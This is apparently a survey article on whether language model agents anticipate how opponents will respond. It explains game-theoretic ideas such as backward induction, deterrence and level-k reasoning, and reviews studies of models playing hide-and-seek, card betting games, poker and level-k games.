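# Do language model agents anticipate how adversaries will respond to their moves?

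## What it takes to anticipate an adversary's response

A language model agent is a language model that pursues a goal by choosing actions over several steps. Some of those actions affect other people, firms or states, who then respond. Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues note in *GENSTRAT* (2026) that experimenters have had such agents run small shops and trade in simulated marketplaces. Payne writes in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) that defence ministries and intelligence agencies are exploring what AI could add to decisions in a crisis. In settings like these, the value of a move depends on how others respond. A price cut wins customers if the rival firm keeps its own price the same, but may only lose money if the rival cuts its price too.

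Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, supplies most of the vocabulary for this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* introduces the subject by comparing kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person. To kick the rock, one needs to know something about its mass and the slope. The person may dodge or hit first, and his response depends partly on what he expects the kicker to do afterward. The question for language model agents is whether they take their opponents' responses and expectations into account when choosing a move.

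### Why winning is weak evidence

Winning doesn't show that an agent anticipates its opponent's responses, because it can also win by luck, by a habit that happens to suit the opponent, or because the opponent is weak. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) took 43 programs from two old programming competitions, some of them deliberately weak, and had them play matches of a thousand throws. One program always throws rock, so a player that always throws paper wins all thousand points from it without anticipating anything. Against the whole field, the same player loses about 614 points a match.

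The following terms let us assess an agent by more than its score. An agent's *best response* is the action with the highest payoff, given what the agent expects the other players to do. An *equilibrium* is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to the others, so no player can gain by changing strategy alone. A *forecast* is an estimate of what the opponent will do next, and a *conditional forecast* is an estimate of what the opponent will do if the agent makes a particular move. Both kinds of forecast depend on an *opponent model*, which is the agent's beliefs about how the other player chooses.

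An agent can easily be good at one of the two kinds of forecast and bad at the other. Suppose a state has provoked its neighbour in two of the past forty months, and the neighbour hit back both times and did nothing in the other thirty-eight months. An agent that said "They will probably hold back" every month would have been right 95 per cent of the time and would look like a good forecaster. But its forecast is useless for deciding whether to provoke the neighbour next month, because it was wrong after both provocations.

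Economists studied a version of this problem long before there were language model agents. In *Payoff Information and Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine (1999) study situations in which every player correctly forecasts the moves others actually make but may still be wrong about how they would respond to an unusual move. Such errors can last indefinitely because ordinary play never produces evidence against them. In *Self-confirming Equilibrium and the Lucas Critique*, Fudenberg and Levine add that whether an error gets corrected depends on its direction. A policy maker who wrongly believes a new move is safe will try it and discover the mistake, while one who wrongly believes it is dangerous will never try it and so never learn otherwise. When an agent advises on war or prices, trying a move that it wrongly believes is safe can do serious harm.

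*EpiAgent* (2026), a method for training language model agents in bargaining and simple poker, has the model guess what its opponent privately knows and then act. The method scores the guess by how well it predicts what the agent observes next, after its own action, so the training comes close to rewarding a forecast conditional on that action.

### Five links from history to payoff

*Beyond Successful Play* (Xie, Zhao and Wilson, 2026) breaks play into a chain: the history of play, a forecast of the opponent, the best response to that forecast, the action taken, and the payoff. The test game is repeated hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker wins a point by choosing the same place as the hider and loses one otherwise, and the hider's points are the reverse. The opponents are programs with known rules, so forecasts can be compared with the true probability of each next move.

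An agent can go wrong at any step. It may misread the history, or read it correctly and still make a bad forecast. In one experiment, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 reported what it thought its opponent believed, then chose the better hiding place in 66.7 per cent of 54 decisions. When the researchers replaced its reports with the opponent's true beliefs, the figure rose to 96.3 per cent, so most of its errors came from misjudging those beliefs.

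An agent can also forecast its adversary's move correctly and still choose a bad response. A hider might rightly expect the seeker to look in the first location, then reason as if it were the seeker and hide there. An agent may also work out the right action and then take a different one, which *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) calls a "knowing–doing gap". The study had language models judge the reasoning traces of poker-playing models (the text a model writes while working towards its answer), and one score measured whether the action matched the reasoning. Bigger models scored better, but mismatches remained.

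The last link, from action to payoff, depends partly on chance. If an opponent picks the first place with probability 0.7, the seeker's best response is to pick it too, but the seeker still loses three rounds in ten. Researchers therefore often prefer to measure *regret*, the average payoff lost by not choosing the best available action. Here the first place is worth 0.4 points a round on average and the second −0.4, so choosing the second has a regret of 0.8, whatever happens in that round.

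Regret removes the effect of luck but does not reveal the forecast, because in this game a seeker who puts the probability at 0.51 makes the same choice as one who puts it at 0.99. A player can therefore choose well while forecasting poorly, as Xie and colleagues found. They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on examples of good moves against a program that models how its opponent learns. As seeker, the model went from losing 13.5 points per fifty-round match to winning 2.3. A second version, trained to write out an estimate of the opponent before moving, also played better in both roles, but its forecasts were poor. On recorded games their mean squared error was 0.131, worse than the 0.052 that a constant guess of 50 per cent would have scored. That check covered only six short histories and used a different answer format from live play, so the exact figures deserve little weight.

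### A game of encroachment

Players in hide-and-seek move simultaneously, but in most confrontations one side moves and the other responds. A small game illustrates the difference. Player A can hold its position or encroach on B's. If A encroaches, B can accept the loss or retaliate.

| Course of play | A's payoff | B's payoff if retaliation is costly | B's payoff if retaliation is cheap |
|---|---|---|---|
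| A holds | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A encroaches, B accepts | +4 | −4 | −4 |
| A encroaches, B retaliates | −6 | −6 | −2 |

The standard method for such a game is *backward induction*, which solves the last choice first, replaces that choice with its result, and works back to the start. B chooses last, and accepting the encroachment gives B −4. If retaliating would give B −6, B accepts. Encroaching is then worth +4 to A and holding is worth 0, so A encroaches. If retaliating would give B −2, B retaliates. Encroaching then gives A −6, so A holds.

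A's own payoffs are identical in the two cases. Whether A should encroach depends on one of B's payoffs, which A has to estimate. If A puts the chance of retaliation at *p*, encroaching is worth 4(1 − *p*) − 6*p*, or 4 − 10*p*, which is positive only when *p* is below 0.4. Here *p* is the chance that B retaliates given that A has encroached. An agent that instead uses the share of all months in which B has retaliated, say 5 per cent, will encroach even if B has retaliated against every past encroachment.

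Now suppose B announces beforehand that it will retaliate. If retaliating would leave B with −6 rather than −4, A should not believe the announcement. Game theorists call such a threat not *credible*, because B has no reason to carry it out. The threat can still be part of an equilibrium. If A expects retaliation, its best response is to hold, and if A holds, B's plan to retaliate doesn't lower its payoff because B never has to act on it. Each strategy is therefore a best response to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that the definition of equilibrium ignores what happens off the path of play. The usual fix is *subgame perfect equilibrium*, which requires best responses at every point the game could reach. Backward induction finds this kind of equilibrium and so rules out the empty threat.

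*Deterrence* means keeping an opponent from acting by making it expect to lose more than it gains. In the cheap column, B deters A without saying anything, provided A knows B's payoffs. In the costly column, B must first commit itself to retaliating. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1960) describes how states do this by stretching a "trip wire" across the enemy's path or staking their honour on a response. Suppose a public pledge adds 3 to B's loss from backing down. B now loses 7 by accepting and still loses 6 by retaliating, so B will retaliate, and A should hold. Schelling also points out that a threat works only if it implies a promise not to strike if A holds. If A expects B to strike either way, holding no longer brings A 0, and the threat gives A no reason to hold.

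So far the game has ended with B's reply. A *second-order response* is a reaction to that reply, by either side or by a third party. Suppose A gets one more move in the cheap column, where it ought to hold in the two-move game. If B retaliates, A can stop, with the payoffs in the table, or escalate, which leaves A at −5 and B at −9. A would escalate, since −5 is better than −6. B foresees this and accepts the encroachment, since −4 is better than −9. A should therefore encroach, but an agent that looks only two moves ahead holds and forgoes 4 points. Looking only two moves ahead can also lead an agent to encroach when it should hold. Suppose that in the costly column, where B accepts, an ally of B answers any encroachment with sanctions that take 5 points from A. A can predict B's reply correctly and still lose a point by encroaching.

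The method is harder to apply to real opponents because it assumes that A knows B's payoffs and that B reasons as A does. Moves also carry information. Dekel and colleagues argue that a player who sees an opponent depart from expected play may reasonably conclude that it was wrong about what the opponent wants. An encroachment that A considers minor can therefore change B's model of A, which B uses to choose its response.

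### When an agent needs no opponent model

An agent does not need a model of its opponent to protect itself in two-player *zero-sum* games, a large class in which one side's gain is exactly the other's loss. If it plays an equilibrium strategy, it does not lose on average, even to an opponent who knows the strategy and responds as well as possible. (If one seat has an advantage, this holds when the players take turns in both seats.) *Student of Games* (2021), which presents a single learning algorithm for games with and without hidden information, calls this "perfect defence". In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to throw at random. Random play needs no opponent model, but it averaged zero against the 43 programs, while the best of them, which predicts its opponents from their past throws, averaged 288 points a match.

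This makes strong results in zero-sum games hard to interpret. Shadarevian and colleagues generated new two-player betting games with cards and solved 27 of them exactly. Five of the most capable models broke even against equilibrium play, at −0.004 chips a deal, which is the best any player can do. The researchers also tested models against fixed programs, with the program's strategy either disclosed or hidden. They scored play on five solved games from 0 for the worst possible response to the program to 1 for the best, though sampling error could push a score above 1. GPT-5.4 scored 1.02 with the strategy disclosed and 0.81 with it hidden, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 1.01 to 0.71. No player could fully exploit a hidden strategy in single deals with no memory of earlier ones, so neither this drop nor the break-even result shows whether the models had a picture of their opponents.

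*Safe Equilibrium* (2022) notes that this protection is lost in games with more than two players, or where the players' interests are not strictly opposed. Following an equilibrium strategy in these games can bring an arbitrarily low payoff. For example, the encroachment game has two equilibria when retaliating lowers B's own payoff: A encroaches and B accepts, or A holds because B would retaliate. If A encroaches as in the first and B retaliates as in the second, each is following an equilibrium strategy, but both end at −6. A can guarantee itself 0 by always holding, but it then gives up 4 points against every opponent that would have accepted. To do better, A has to know whether B would accept or retaliate.

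Most real conflicts are of this second kind. Schelling argues that pure conflict would arise in a war of extermination and hardly anywhere else, because adversaries nearly always share an interest in avoiding some outcomes. Threats depend on that shared interest. *The Diplomacy of Violence* explains that coercion needs an opponent who can be better off complying and a coercer who does not simply delight in the opponent's pain. If every loss to A were an equal gain to B, B would inflict it whenever it could, so B could not offer to hold back in return for A's restraint. An agent that excels at poker has therefore practised in games where deterrence cannot occur.

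### Moves ahead and beliefs about beliefs

People use "thinking several steps ahead" for two different abilities. One is anticipating *orders of response*, the successive moves players make over time, as when A encroaches, B retaliates, and A escalates. A single move by one player is a *ply*, and an agent's lookahead depth is the number of plies it considers before choosing. The other is reasoning through *levels of reasoning*, the layers of beliefs about beliefs that players can hold even at a single moment. Level-k models rank players by how many of these layers they reason through.

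The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a game that requires almost no lookahead but endless levels of reasoning about what the other player expects. A fugitive must cross a river by one of three bridges, one safe, one under falling rocks and one full of cobras, while an armed pursuer waits at one of them. Each makes one choice without seeing the other's. She will expect him at the safe bridge, so he should take the one under falling rocks, but she can work this out too, and so on without limit. The reverse is true of an opponent that follows a published rule. Planning against it may require looking twenty plies ahead, but it doesn't require reasoning about beliefs.

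Payne had both sides in his simulated nuclear crises move at the same time for a related reason. He argues that if one side could see the other's choice first, the crisis would reduce to a backward-induction problem. Even in games with turns, the two abilities can be hard to separate. In the encroachment game with escalation, A has to look three plies ahead and also judge whether B believes that A would escalate. If A looks ahead correctly but misjudges what B believes, it encroaches, B retaliates, and A's best remaining payoff is −5.

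## Working out what an opponent is like from its past moves

An agent usually has to model its opponent from the opponent's past moves. But a short history fits many kinds of opponent, and different kinds can call for opposite moves.

Suppose a game of hide-and-seek has two hiding places, left and right. Over four rounds, the seeker looks left, left, right, right, while the hider hides right, right, right, left. The hider may be choosing at random with a preference for the right, which it picked three times. Or it may be following *win-stay, lose-shift*, a rule that repeats a choice after a win and switches after a loss. This also fits, since the hider stayed put after winning each of the first two rounds and moved after losing the third. In the fifth round, a hider choosing at random with that preference will probably go right, while one following the rule will stay left because it won the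 fourth.

The seeker can weigh the two kinds of hider using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a belief given new evidence. The random hider had a probability of 0.75³ × 0.25, or about 0.11, of making these four moves. The rule-follower had a probability of 0.5, if it tossed a coin for its first place. A seeker that initially thought the two kinds were equally common should now be 83 per cent sure that it faces the rule-follower, and should expect left with a probability of 0.87. A seeker that initially thought 19 hiders in 20 were random should expect left with a probability of only 0.40, so it should look right. Both seekers reason correctly from the same moves, but their predictions differ because they started with different *priors*, the beliefs they held before seeing any moves.

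The prior matters less as rounds accumulate, provided the opponent stays the same, but many opponents change. A hider that notices the seeker's habits will change its own, and its early moves then no longer show how it plays. Even knowing exactly what an opponent will do next may not be enough to predict its later moves. Xie and colleagues built versions of a learning program that were equally likely to choose a given place this round but would revise that probability differently afterward. An agent facing a learner also has to decide how quickly to discount old evidence. *SAGE* (2026), a method for game-playing language models, gives the model one summary of everything the opponent has done and another of its recent moves.

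### Hide-and-seek against programs that learn

In their main tests, Xie and colleagues had language models play 20 matches of 50 rounds against each program, as seeker and as hider. Three of the six main programs follow simple rules: one favours a randomly selected place, one learns which place has given the highest reward, and one uses win-stay, lose-shift. The other three learn by modelling the player. The simplest estimates how often the player picks each place. The next models the player as a learner of that kind, and the most complex allows for either possibility.

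The researchers measured payoff, regret and forecast accuracy. They scored accuracy by squared error, so a forecast of 0.6 scores 0.04 when the true probability is 0.8, and a perfect forecast scores zero. They compared each model with a constant guess of 0.5, which requires no knowledge of the opponent.

To find out where GPT-5.4 goes wrong, researchers gave it recorded matches, keeping the history the same while varying the other information it received. Its errors did not come from calculation. When given a program's exact rules and its own working from earlier rounds, GPT-5.4 made forecasts within 0.001 of the true probability in 52 of 54 cases.

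GPT-5.4 did much worse when it had to work out what the opponent was like from past moves alone. Over 24 new matches of ten rounds, its forecasts had a mean squared error of 0.064. When the prompt also asked what the opponent believed about GPT-5.4's next move, the error was 0.059, a difference that could be due to chance. Its estimates of those beliefs had an error of 0.027, about twice the constant guess's 0.013.

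GPT-5.4 could have learned more from those histories. A separate predictor reached a forecast error of 0.019 from the same observations. The comparison favours the predictor, because it had been trained on other matches against the same programs, which in effect gave it a good prior about them, while GPT-5.4 had no such preparation.

Giving GPT-5.4 its opponent's true beliefs raised its share of best choices from 66.7 to 96.3 per cent, cut its forecast error from 0.043 to 0.015, and reduced its regret by 0.19 points a round. It chose much better with true beliefs than with beliefs copied from other matches, so it was responding to their content and not merely to being given beliefs. However, this is an easy test of using information, because a hider that expects the seeker to look left will tend to hide on the right, and predicting that from the hider's belief takes almost no reasoning.

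In live play, the researchers also asked GPT-5.4 to write down the opponent's strategy, its likely next move and the best response to it before acting. Against the most complex learner, this raised GPT-5.4's score by nine points a match when it was the hider but had no clear effect when it was the seeker.

### What training taught a smaller model

Training the small model Qwen2.5-7B on good moves improved its play but did not make its forecasts accurate. The improvement also did not carry over reliably to a different opponent. Against GPT-5.4, the trained model won 1.9 points a match as seeker and lost 14.7 as hider.

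Xie and colleagues therefore trained Qwen on the forecasts themselves. Each example contained a history, a description of the opponent (its type and settings) and the true probability of its next move. On 60 new matches, the forecast error fell from 0.081 to 0.010, compared with 0.059 for the constant guess. But on another set of matches, removing the description raised the trained model's error from 0.012 to 0.052. Qwen had learned to combine the description with the history, and it lost much of its skill when given only the history.

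Leaving the description out of half the training examples improved the model's forecasts when it saw only histories. The researchers continued the training in two ways, with the same number of updates and the same target answers, and tested both versions on histories alone. The version that always saw a description during training scored 0.049, and the one that saw it half the time scored 0.034 (lower is better). Forecasts improved for the two more complex learners but got worse for the simplest one. For the most complex learner, there was too little evidence to show that the improved model beat a constant guess.

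Another experiment trained Qwen with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for accurate probabilities and for answers whose parts agreed with one another, instead of showing it correct answers. After 120 updates, its forecast, stated best action and final move were consistent more than 99 per cent of the time. But its forecasts were less accurate than the constant guess, with an error of 0.117 compared with 0.078, so it was reasoning consistently from a wrong idea of the opponent.

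### Betting games with unfamiliar rules

Shadarevian and colleagues tested later models than GPT-5.4, in richer games than hide-and-seek, which offers only two actions. Their system, GENSTRAT, generates card games with new combinations of betting, auctions, peeking and swapping, so a model cannot have memorised the solutions. Twelve models, the newest of which were GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, played more than 40,000 matches on 50 of these games. Each match was a single deal, and a player could learn about its opponent only from the moves it could see in that deal.

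GPT-6 Astra came first overall. On the 24 games where the researchers could score each decision exactly, it chose an action with zero regret 99.1 per cent of the time. Most of the other leading models did so between 87 and 95 per cent of the time on the hardest third of those games. The researchers calculated regret on the assumption that the rest of the deal follows equilibrium play, so the score measures how soundly Astra plays against a perfect opponent and gives little evidence of how well it reads one that makes mistakes.

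In one small game with three cards, a jack, a queen and a king, both players know who holds the queen. When the other player bets, the player with the queen must decide whether that player has the king or is bluffing with the jack. At equilibrium, a player with the jack bluffs nine times in thirteen, which makes calling and folding equally good for the player with the queen. GPT-5.4 and Astra both worked this out. In the tournament, however, players who bet almost always held the king. GPT-5.4 folded its queens, which happened to be right against opponents who never bluffed. Astra bluffed against Llama 3.3 70B, an older open model that calls with the queen every time, and lost six chips per bluff. Astra did almost a chip per deal worse than the average model in this game, though it had met only a few opponents there.

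Shadarevian and colleagues attribute the difference between the models in this game to the models' priors about the opponent. A player with only one deal to go on has little else to judge by. Bluffing would have been right against an opponent that folded its queens, but Astra couldn't tell from the deal whether it was facing one.

The researchers measured how much knowing the opponent helps by having models play against fixed programs that were either shown to them or hidden. Three of the models had written these programs for 20 of the games. On identical deals, seeing the program raised results by an average of 0.72 chips a game (95 per cent interval 0.19 to 1.30). The efficiency scores below run from 0 for the worst response to 1 for the best.

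| Player | Gain from seeing the program, chips a game (95% interval) | Efficiency, program shown | Efficiency, program hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | +0.87 (0.27 to 1.53) | 1.02 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.90 (−0.23 to 2.08) | 1.01 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.45 (−0.55 to 1.53) | 0.53 | 0.53 |

When the prompt included the program containing the opponent's full strategy, the two stronger models responded nearly as well as possible. Llama's efficiency was the same with or without the program, about halfway between the worst response and the best.

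The researchers also had a language model grade the reasoning behind 9,778 moves, with separate scores from 0 to 3 for how far it modelled the opponent, how well it used the player's own cards, and how far ahead it planned. They then tested whether each kind of reasoning went with better results in the games that demand it most. An extra point for reasoning about one's own cards was worth 0.59 chips more in the third of games where private information matters most than in the third where it matters least. The corresponding figure was 0.69 for planning and 0.08 for reasoning about the opponent, the latter well within sampling error. Four different graders agreed on this pattern.

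These results are correlations, so they don't show that thinking about opponents is useless. The match format also gives players little information about their opponents. A player that meets its opponent for only one deal can reason at length about what that opponent is like and still be guessing.

### Poker with a notebook

Over many hands of poker, an agent can learn from how its opponent has played. *Suspicion-Agent* (2023) was an early attempt to have a language model reason about opponents in games with hidden cards. It prompted GPT-4 without training it further, and the agent beat older game-learning algorithms.

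In *Readable Minds*, Lin and Hou (2026) ran 20 sessions of Texas Hold'em, each with three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 playing up to 100 hands. In half the sessions, the agents could keep a file of notes between hands. Their notes began with labels such as "aggressive player" and soon included predictions. One agent wrote that an opponent called Doyle "folds to aggression on the turn", the fourth shared card. The agent acted on this conditional forecast by raising with a weak hand in three successive rounds of betting, and Doyle folded.

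Lin and Hou forbade some agents to write files, and those agents showed no sign of modelling their opponents. The study's design partly explains the contrast with agents that had files, because Lin and Hou looked for opponent models in the files.

Lin and Hou also tested whether the notes were true by comparing 56 descriptions of opponents with how those opponents had played. The descriptions pointed in the right direction 55.4 per cent of the time, a rate that guessing could easily produce. They did contain some information, since the more emphatic descriptions tended to be of players who differed more from the rest of the table. The agents acted on their notes anyway, and those that also had advice on poker strategy bluffed in 18.2 per cent of hands because they predicted that a particular opponent would fold.

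However, all three players were the same model, so there may have been few real differences between them to notice. A game with different models or people would be a fairer test of the notes.

### Is inference really the harder part?

Xie and colleagues conclude that using information about an opponent is easier than inferring it, even for a frontier model. Results from the betting games and the poker notes seem consistent with this. But the comparison often makes models look worse at inference than they are, because a description of an opponent can contain far more information than its past moves do. For instance, even a perfect reasoner would have done worse in the betting games with the programs hidden. It is better to compare a model with what a good statistician could have inferred from the same moves. The separate predictor in hide-and-seek comes closest to this standard, and GPT-5.4's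 error was about three times the predictor's.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found models that had information about their opponent but failed to use it. The study tested three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B, in two-action games against an opponent that drew every move from the same fixed probabilities. The researchers used simple statistical predictors called *probes* to estimate those probabilities from the numbers inside the model just before it chose a move. These estimates were more accurate than the ones the models gave when asked. In about 95 per cent of games, the best response to the probes' estimates would have produced a higher payoff than the model's actual play. When the researchers put the estimates in the prompt, the models changed their choices but did not consistently get higher payoffs.

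Inferring what a fixed opponent is like takes little more than counting how often it has chosen each action. Sobotka and colleagues made the task harder by having the models identify which of two types of opponent they faced. When the types differed in a single set of probabilities, probes of the larger models identified the right type more than 75 per cent of the time. When each type behaved differently in "red" and "blue" rounds, accuracy fell below 65 per cent. Inference also got worse as play went on. In the two-action games, the models' internal estimates at first changed roughly in line with Bayes' rule. By the tenth round, the correlation between their changes and the Bayesian ones had fallen to less than half its initial value, and the models were reacting too little to new moves.

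The models also differ, and weaker ones often fail to act on their own predictions. In separate trials by Xie and colleagues, an untrained Qwen2.5-7B wrote down a prediction and then a best action. The action fitted the prediction in only 394 of 1,000 decisions as seeker, but in 959 as hider. In a smaller test, GPT-5.4's action fitted its prediction in all 54 decisions. *Position* (2024) critiques the usual tests of whether models understand other minds. It reports that open models playing rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always threw rock soon predicted rock, but kept choosing all three throws about equally often. The instructions may also matter. Sobotka and colleagues' prompt for the two-action games told the models to answer with only the letter of an action, which left no room to work out a response in writing.

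So the claim that it is easier to use a description of an opponent than to infer what the opponent is like from its past moves holds best for strong models given a clear description. The description may not help weaker models at all, as Llama's results in the betting games suggest.

There is also evidence that strong models infer what an opponent is like better than the hide-and-seek results suggest. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and people play rock-paper-scissors against three programs that differ in how deeply they reason about the player. GPT-5 scored higher than the people against all three. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to the choices to estimate what each player believed about its opponent. By the end of 40 rounds, GPT-5's estimated beliefs favoured the right program more strongly than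 the people's did.

This result conflicts with the hide-and-seek result less than it seems to. Sohail and colleagues inferred beliefs from choices, while Xie and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to state them. A player can choose well even with a poor estimate of the exact probabilities. The statistical model also covers only a few levels of reasoning, whereas GPT-5.4 had no list of candidates. The contest between GPT-5 and people was also uneven, because GPT-5 saw a written record of the last ten rounds and the people had to remember them.

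A second game in the same study shows that payoff can be a misleading measure of how well a model predicts its opponent. The model plays an employee who chooses whether to work or shirk, against a program that decides whether to inspect. Sohail and colleagues asked three older models to predict the employer's move before choosing their own. GPT-4.1's predictions were better than chance, DeepSeek's were no better, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's were worse than chance. All three models still earned more than they had without predicting, and Gemini's average rose from 14.2 to 22.4 cents a round. They probably earned more because predicting made their own moves less predictable. Without it, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 had shirked in at least 95 per cent of rounds, which an employer that learns can easily exploit.

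Xie and colleagues suggest that a better test for future work would use opponents whose moves and rewards look alike at first but who later respond differently. An agent that had only learned a habit would then do worse than one that had understood its opponent.

Such a test would still use opponents that do not care how others see them. Real adversaries may want an agent to misread them, and Sobotka and colleagues describe one way they could achieve this. Fifteen rounds into a game, Llama 3.1's internal record of the opponent's first and latest moves was easy to read, but the moves in between were harder to recover. An adversary could cooperate at the start, exploit the agent in the middle rounds, and cooperate again towards the end, with little lasting damage to its reputation.

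## How many levels of reasoning about the opponent models can carry out

The level in *level-k reasoning* is the number of layers of beliefs about beliefs a player works through. A level-0 player ignores the other players and picks at random or takes whatever looks best at first glance. A level-1 player assumes the others are at level 0 and chooses the best response to them, a level-2 player assumes they are at level 1 and does the same, and so on. Formally, a(k) = BR(a(k − 1)), where a(k) is the action of a level-k player, BR means "best response to", and a(0) is fixed in advance.

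The idea comes from experiments on people that Stahl and Wilson, and separately Nagel, published in the mid-1990s. In Nagel's game, the *beauty contest*, everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the number closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Random guesses average 50, so a level-1 player guesses 33, a level-2 player 22 and a level-3 player 15. The only equilibrium is for everyone to guess 0. Nagel's participants guessed 36.7 on average, as Teo (2026) notes in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*. Kader and Lee (2024) write in *The Emergence of Strategic Reasoning of Large Language Models* that people are usually a mixture of levels 0, 1 and 2, and few reach the equilibrium.

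The aim is to reason one level above the other players, so more levels are not always better. The average guess in Nagel's group was 36.7, which made the target about 24.5, so a level-2 guess of 22 would have come much closer than the equilibrium guess of 0. A related model, the *cognitive hierarchy*, assumes that each player expects the others to be a mixture of all the lower levels. If the average depth is 1.5, a level-2 player expects 40 per cent of the others to be at level 0 and 60 per cent at level 1, and so guesses 27 instead of 22.

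### A game with a different answer at every level

The beauty contest is a poor test of language models because textbooks and papers have discussed it for decades. A less famous alternative is the *11–20 game*, in which two players each request between 11 and 20 shekels. Each player receives the amount they request, and a player who requests exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more.

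*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) changes the game's numbers so that the published solution no longer works. Players request between 50 and 70. The bonus is 24 for requesting exactly 2 less than the other player and 8 for requesting exactly 1 less. A level-0 player ignores the bonuses and requests 70.

| Other player's request | Payoff from requesting 2 less | Payoff from requesting 1 less | Payoff from requesting 70 |
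|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (level 0) | 68 + 24 = 92 | 69 + 8 = 77 | 70 |
| 68 (level 1) | 66 + 24 = 90 | 67 + 8 = 75 | 70 |
| 60 (level 5) | 58 + 24 = 82 | 59 + 8 = 67 | 70 |
| 52 (level 9) | 50 + 24 = 74 | 51 + 8 = 59 | 70 |

A player at each level therefore requests 2 less than a player one level below, down to 50 at level 10. Nobody can undercut 50, so the best response to it is 70, and the cycle starts again.

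A small miscount greatly reduces a player's payoff in this game. The best response to a level-5 opponent, which requests 60, is to request 58, for a payoff of 82. A player that stops one level short also requests 60 and gets no bonus, so it does worse than if it had requested 70 without thinking about the opponent at all.

In many games, a player's action does not reveal their level of reasoning, because different levels lead to the same action. Suppose two players each claim some of five books, and neither gets any if the claims add up to more than five. If a level-0 player claims three, a level-1 player claims the remaining two, and a level-2 player claims three again. A claim of three could therefore come from a level-0 or a level-2 player. Zhang and Sarkar found this flaw in a negotiation game that an earlier study had used to measure depth of reasoning, so they require a game to have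 a different action for every level they want to test.

The request game meets this condition, but a model could still find the answers by repeatedly subtracting 2, without considering what anyone believes. Zhang and Sarkar designed a *ring game* to detect this. Five players sit in a circle and each picks a number from 1 to 20, which is also their basic payoff. A player gets 10 more for being exactly 3 below the left-hand neighbour, and 3 more for being exactly 7 above the right-hand one. The first four levels pick 20, 17, 14 and 11. Subtracting 3 again gives 8, which earns 18 with the first bonus, but picking 18 earns 21 with the second. The sequence therefore jumps to 18 and continues 15, 12, 19, 16, 13. A model that kept subtracting 3 would give the wrong answer at level 4.

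### Playing against an opponent whose level is known

Zhang and Sarkar tested four models on these two games and two others. One was an auction in which both players pay their bids and the higher bidder wins 12. The other was a demand game over a prize of 20. If the two demands add up to more than 20, the player who demanded less gets 80 per cent of its demand and the other gets nothing. Opponents ranged from level 0 to level 9, so the model's target depth, one level above its opponent's, ranged from 1 to 10. Each model faced each opponent 20 times in every game. In one condition, the prompt described how deeply the opponent reasons. In the other, the model had to infer the opponent's level from 30 past moves that it could look up.

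The table gives the percentage of exactly right answers, first with the level described and then with the level inferred.

| Model | Request game | Ring game | Auction | Demand game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 91.0 / 90.5 | 86.0 / 64.4 | 92.5 / 10.0 | 83.5 / 1.0 |
| DeepSeek v4 Pro | 89.5 / 80.5 | 86.7 / 55.0 | 91.0 / 18.0 | 86.5 / 0.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 88.5 / 90.0 | 71.1 / 65.6 | 87.5 / 14.0 | 88.0 / 2.5 |
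| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.0 / 81.0 | 41.1 / 61.1 | 54.0 / 14.0 | 49.0 / 2.0 |

When the prompt described the opponent's level, three of the models were usually exactly right, although Gemma began to fail at depths 9 and 10. All four nearly always chose an action that fitted the belief they had written down.

Sonnet was right only about half the time because it tended to stop one level short at target depths above 4, though its individual steps were sound. Counting answers within one level of the target, it scored at least 91 per cent in every game. For opponents up to level 3, the prompts described the reasoning in ordinary language, with phrases such as "a basic strategic thinker". From level 4, they only named the level. Sonnet's errors began at the same point, so the experiment cannot show whether the greater depth or the change in wording caused them.

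### Reasoning or recall?

A model that has read about a game may know the answer without working it out. *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates* (Gao, Burtch and colleagues, 2024) found signs of this in eight early models, each of which played the original 11–20 game 1,000 times. All but GPT-3.5 mostly requested 20 or 19 (levels 0 and 1), whereas people typically request 17 (level 3). Yet other studies had found models reasoning at least as deeply as people in the beauty contest. The eight models could recite the instructions of the classic games that test depth of reasoning, but not those of the 11–20 game.

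Zhang and Sarkar cite two studies from 2026 with similar findings. Nie and colleagues found that models did far worse in games with randomly generated payoffs than in well-known games. When Georgousis and colleagues altered the payoffs of familiar games, models kept playing the familiar strategy even though the equilibrium had changed.

Remembered answers cannot easily explain how well models did when they knew the opponent's level, because Zhang and Sarkar had altered the familiar games and invented the ring game. In the other three games, the right answer changes by the same amount from each level to the next, so a model could have extrapolated from the first two levels. But three of the models also scored between 71 and 87 per cent in the ring game, where extrapolation fails from level 4.

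Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli (2025) made a similar check in *LLMs as Strategic Agents*, using a payoff table with no story or name attached. Most of the models they tested could still work out best responses at fairly deep levels. So recall is a good explanation for some of the older beauty-contest scores, but a poor one for recent models' ability to follow a chain of best responses when given the point where it should end.

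### Inferring the level from past moves

Accuracy fell sharply in three of the four games when models had to infer the opponent's level, even though the figures in the table come from the least random of three sets of histories. Similarly, in the hide-and-seek experiment, GPT-5.4 did much better with information about its opponent than with past moves alone.

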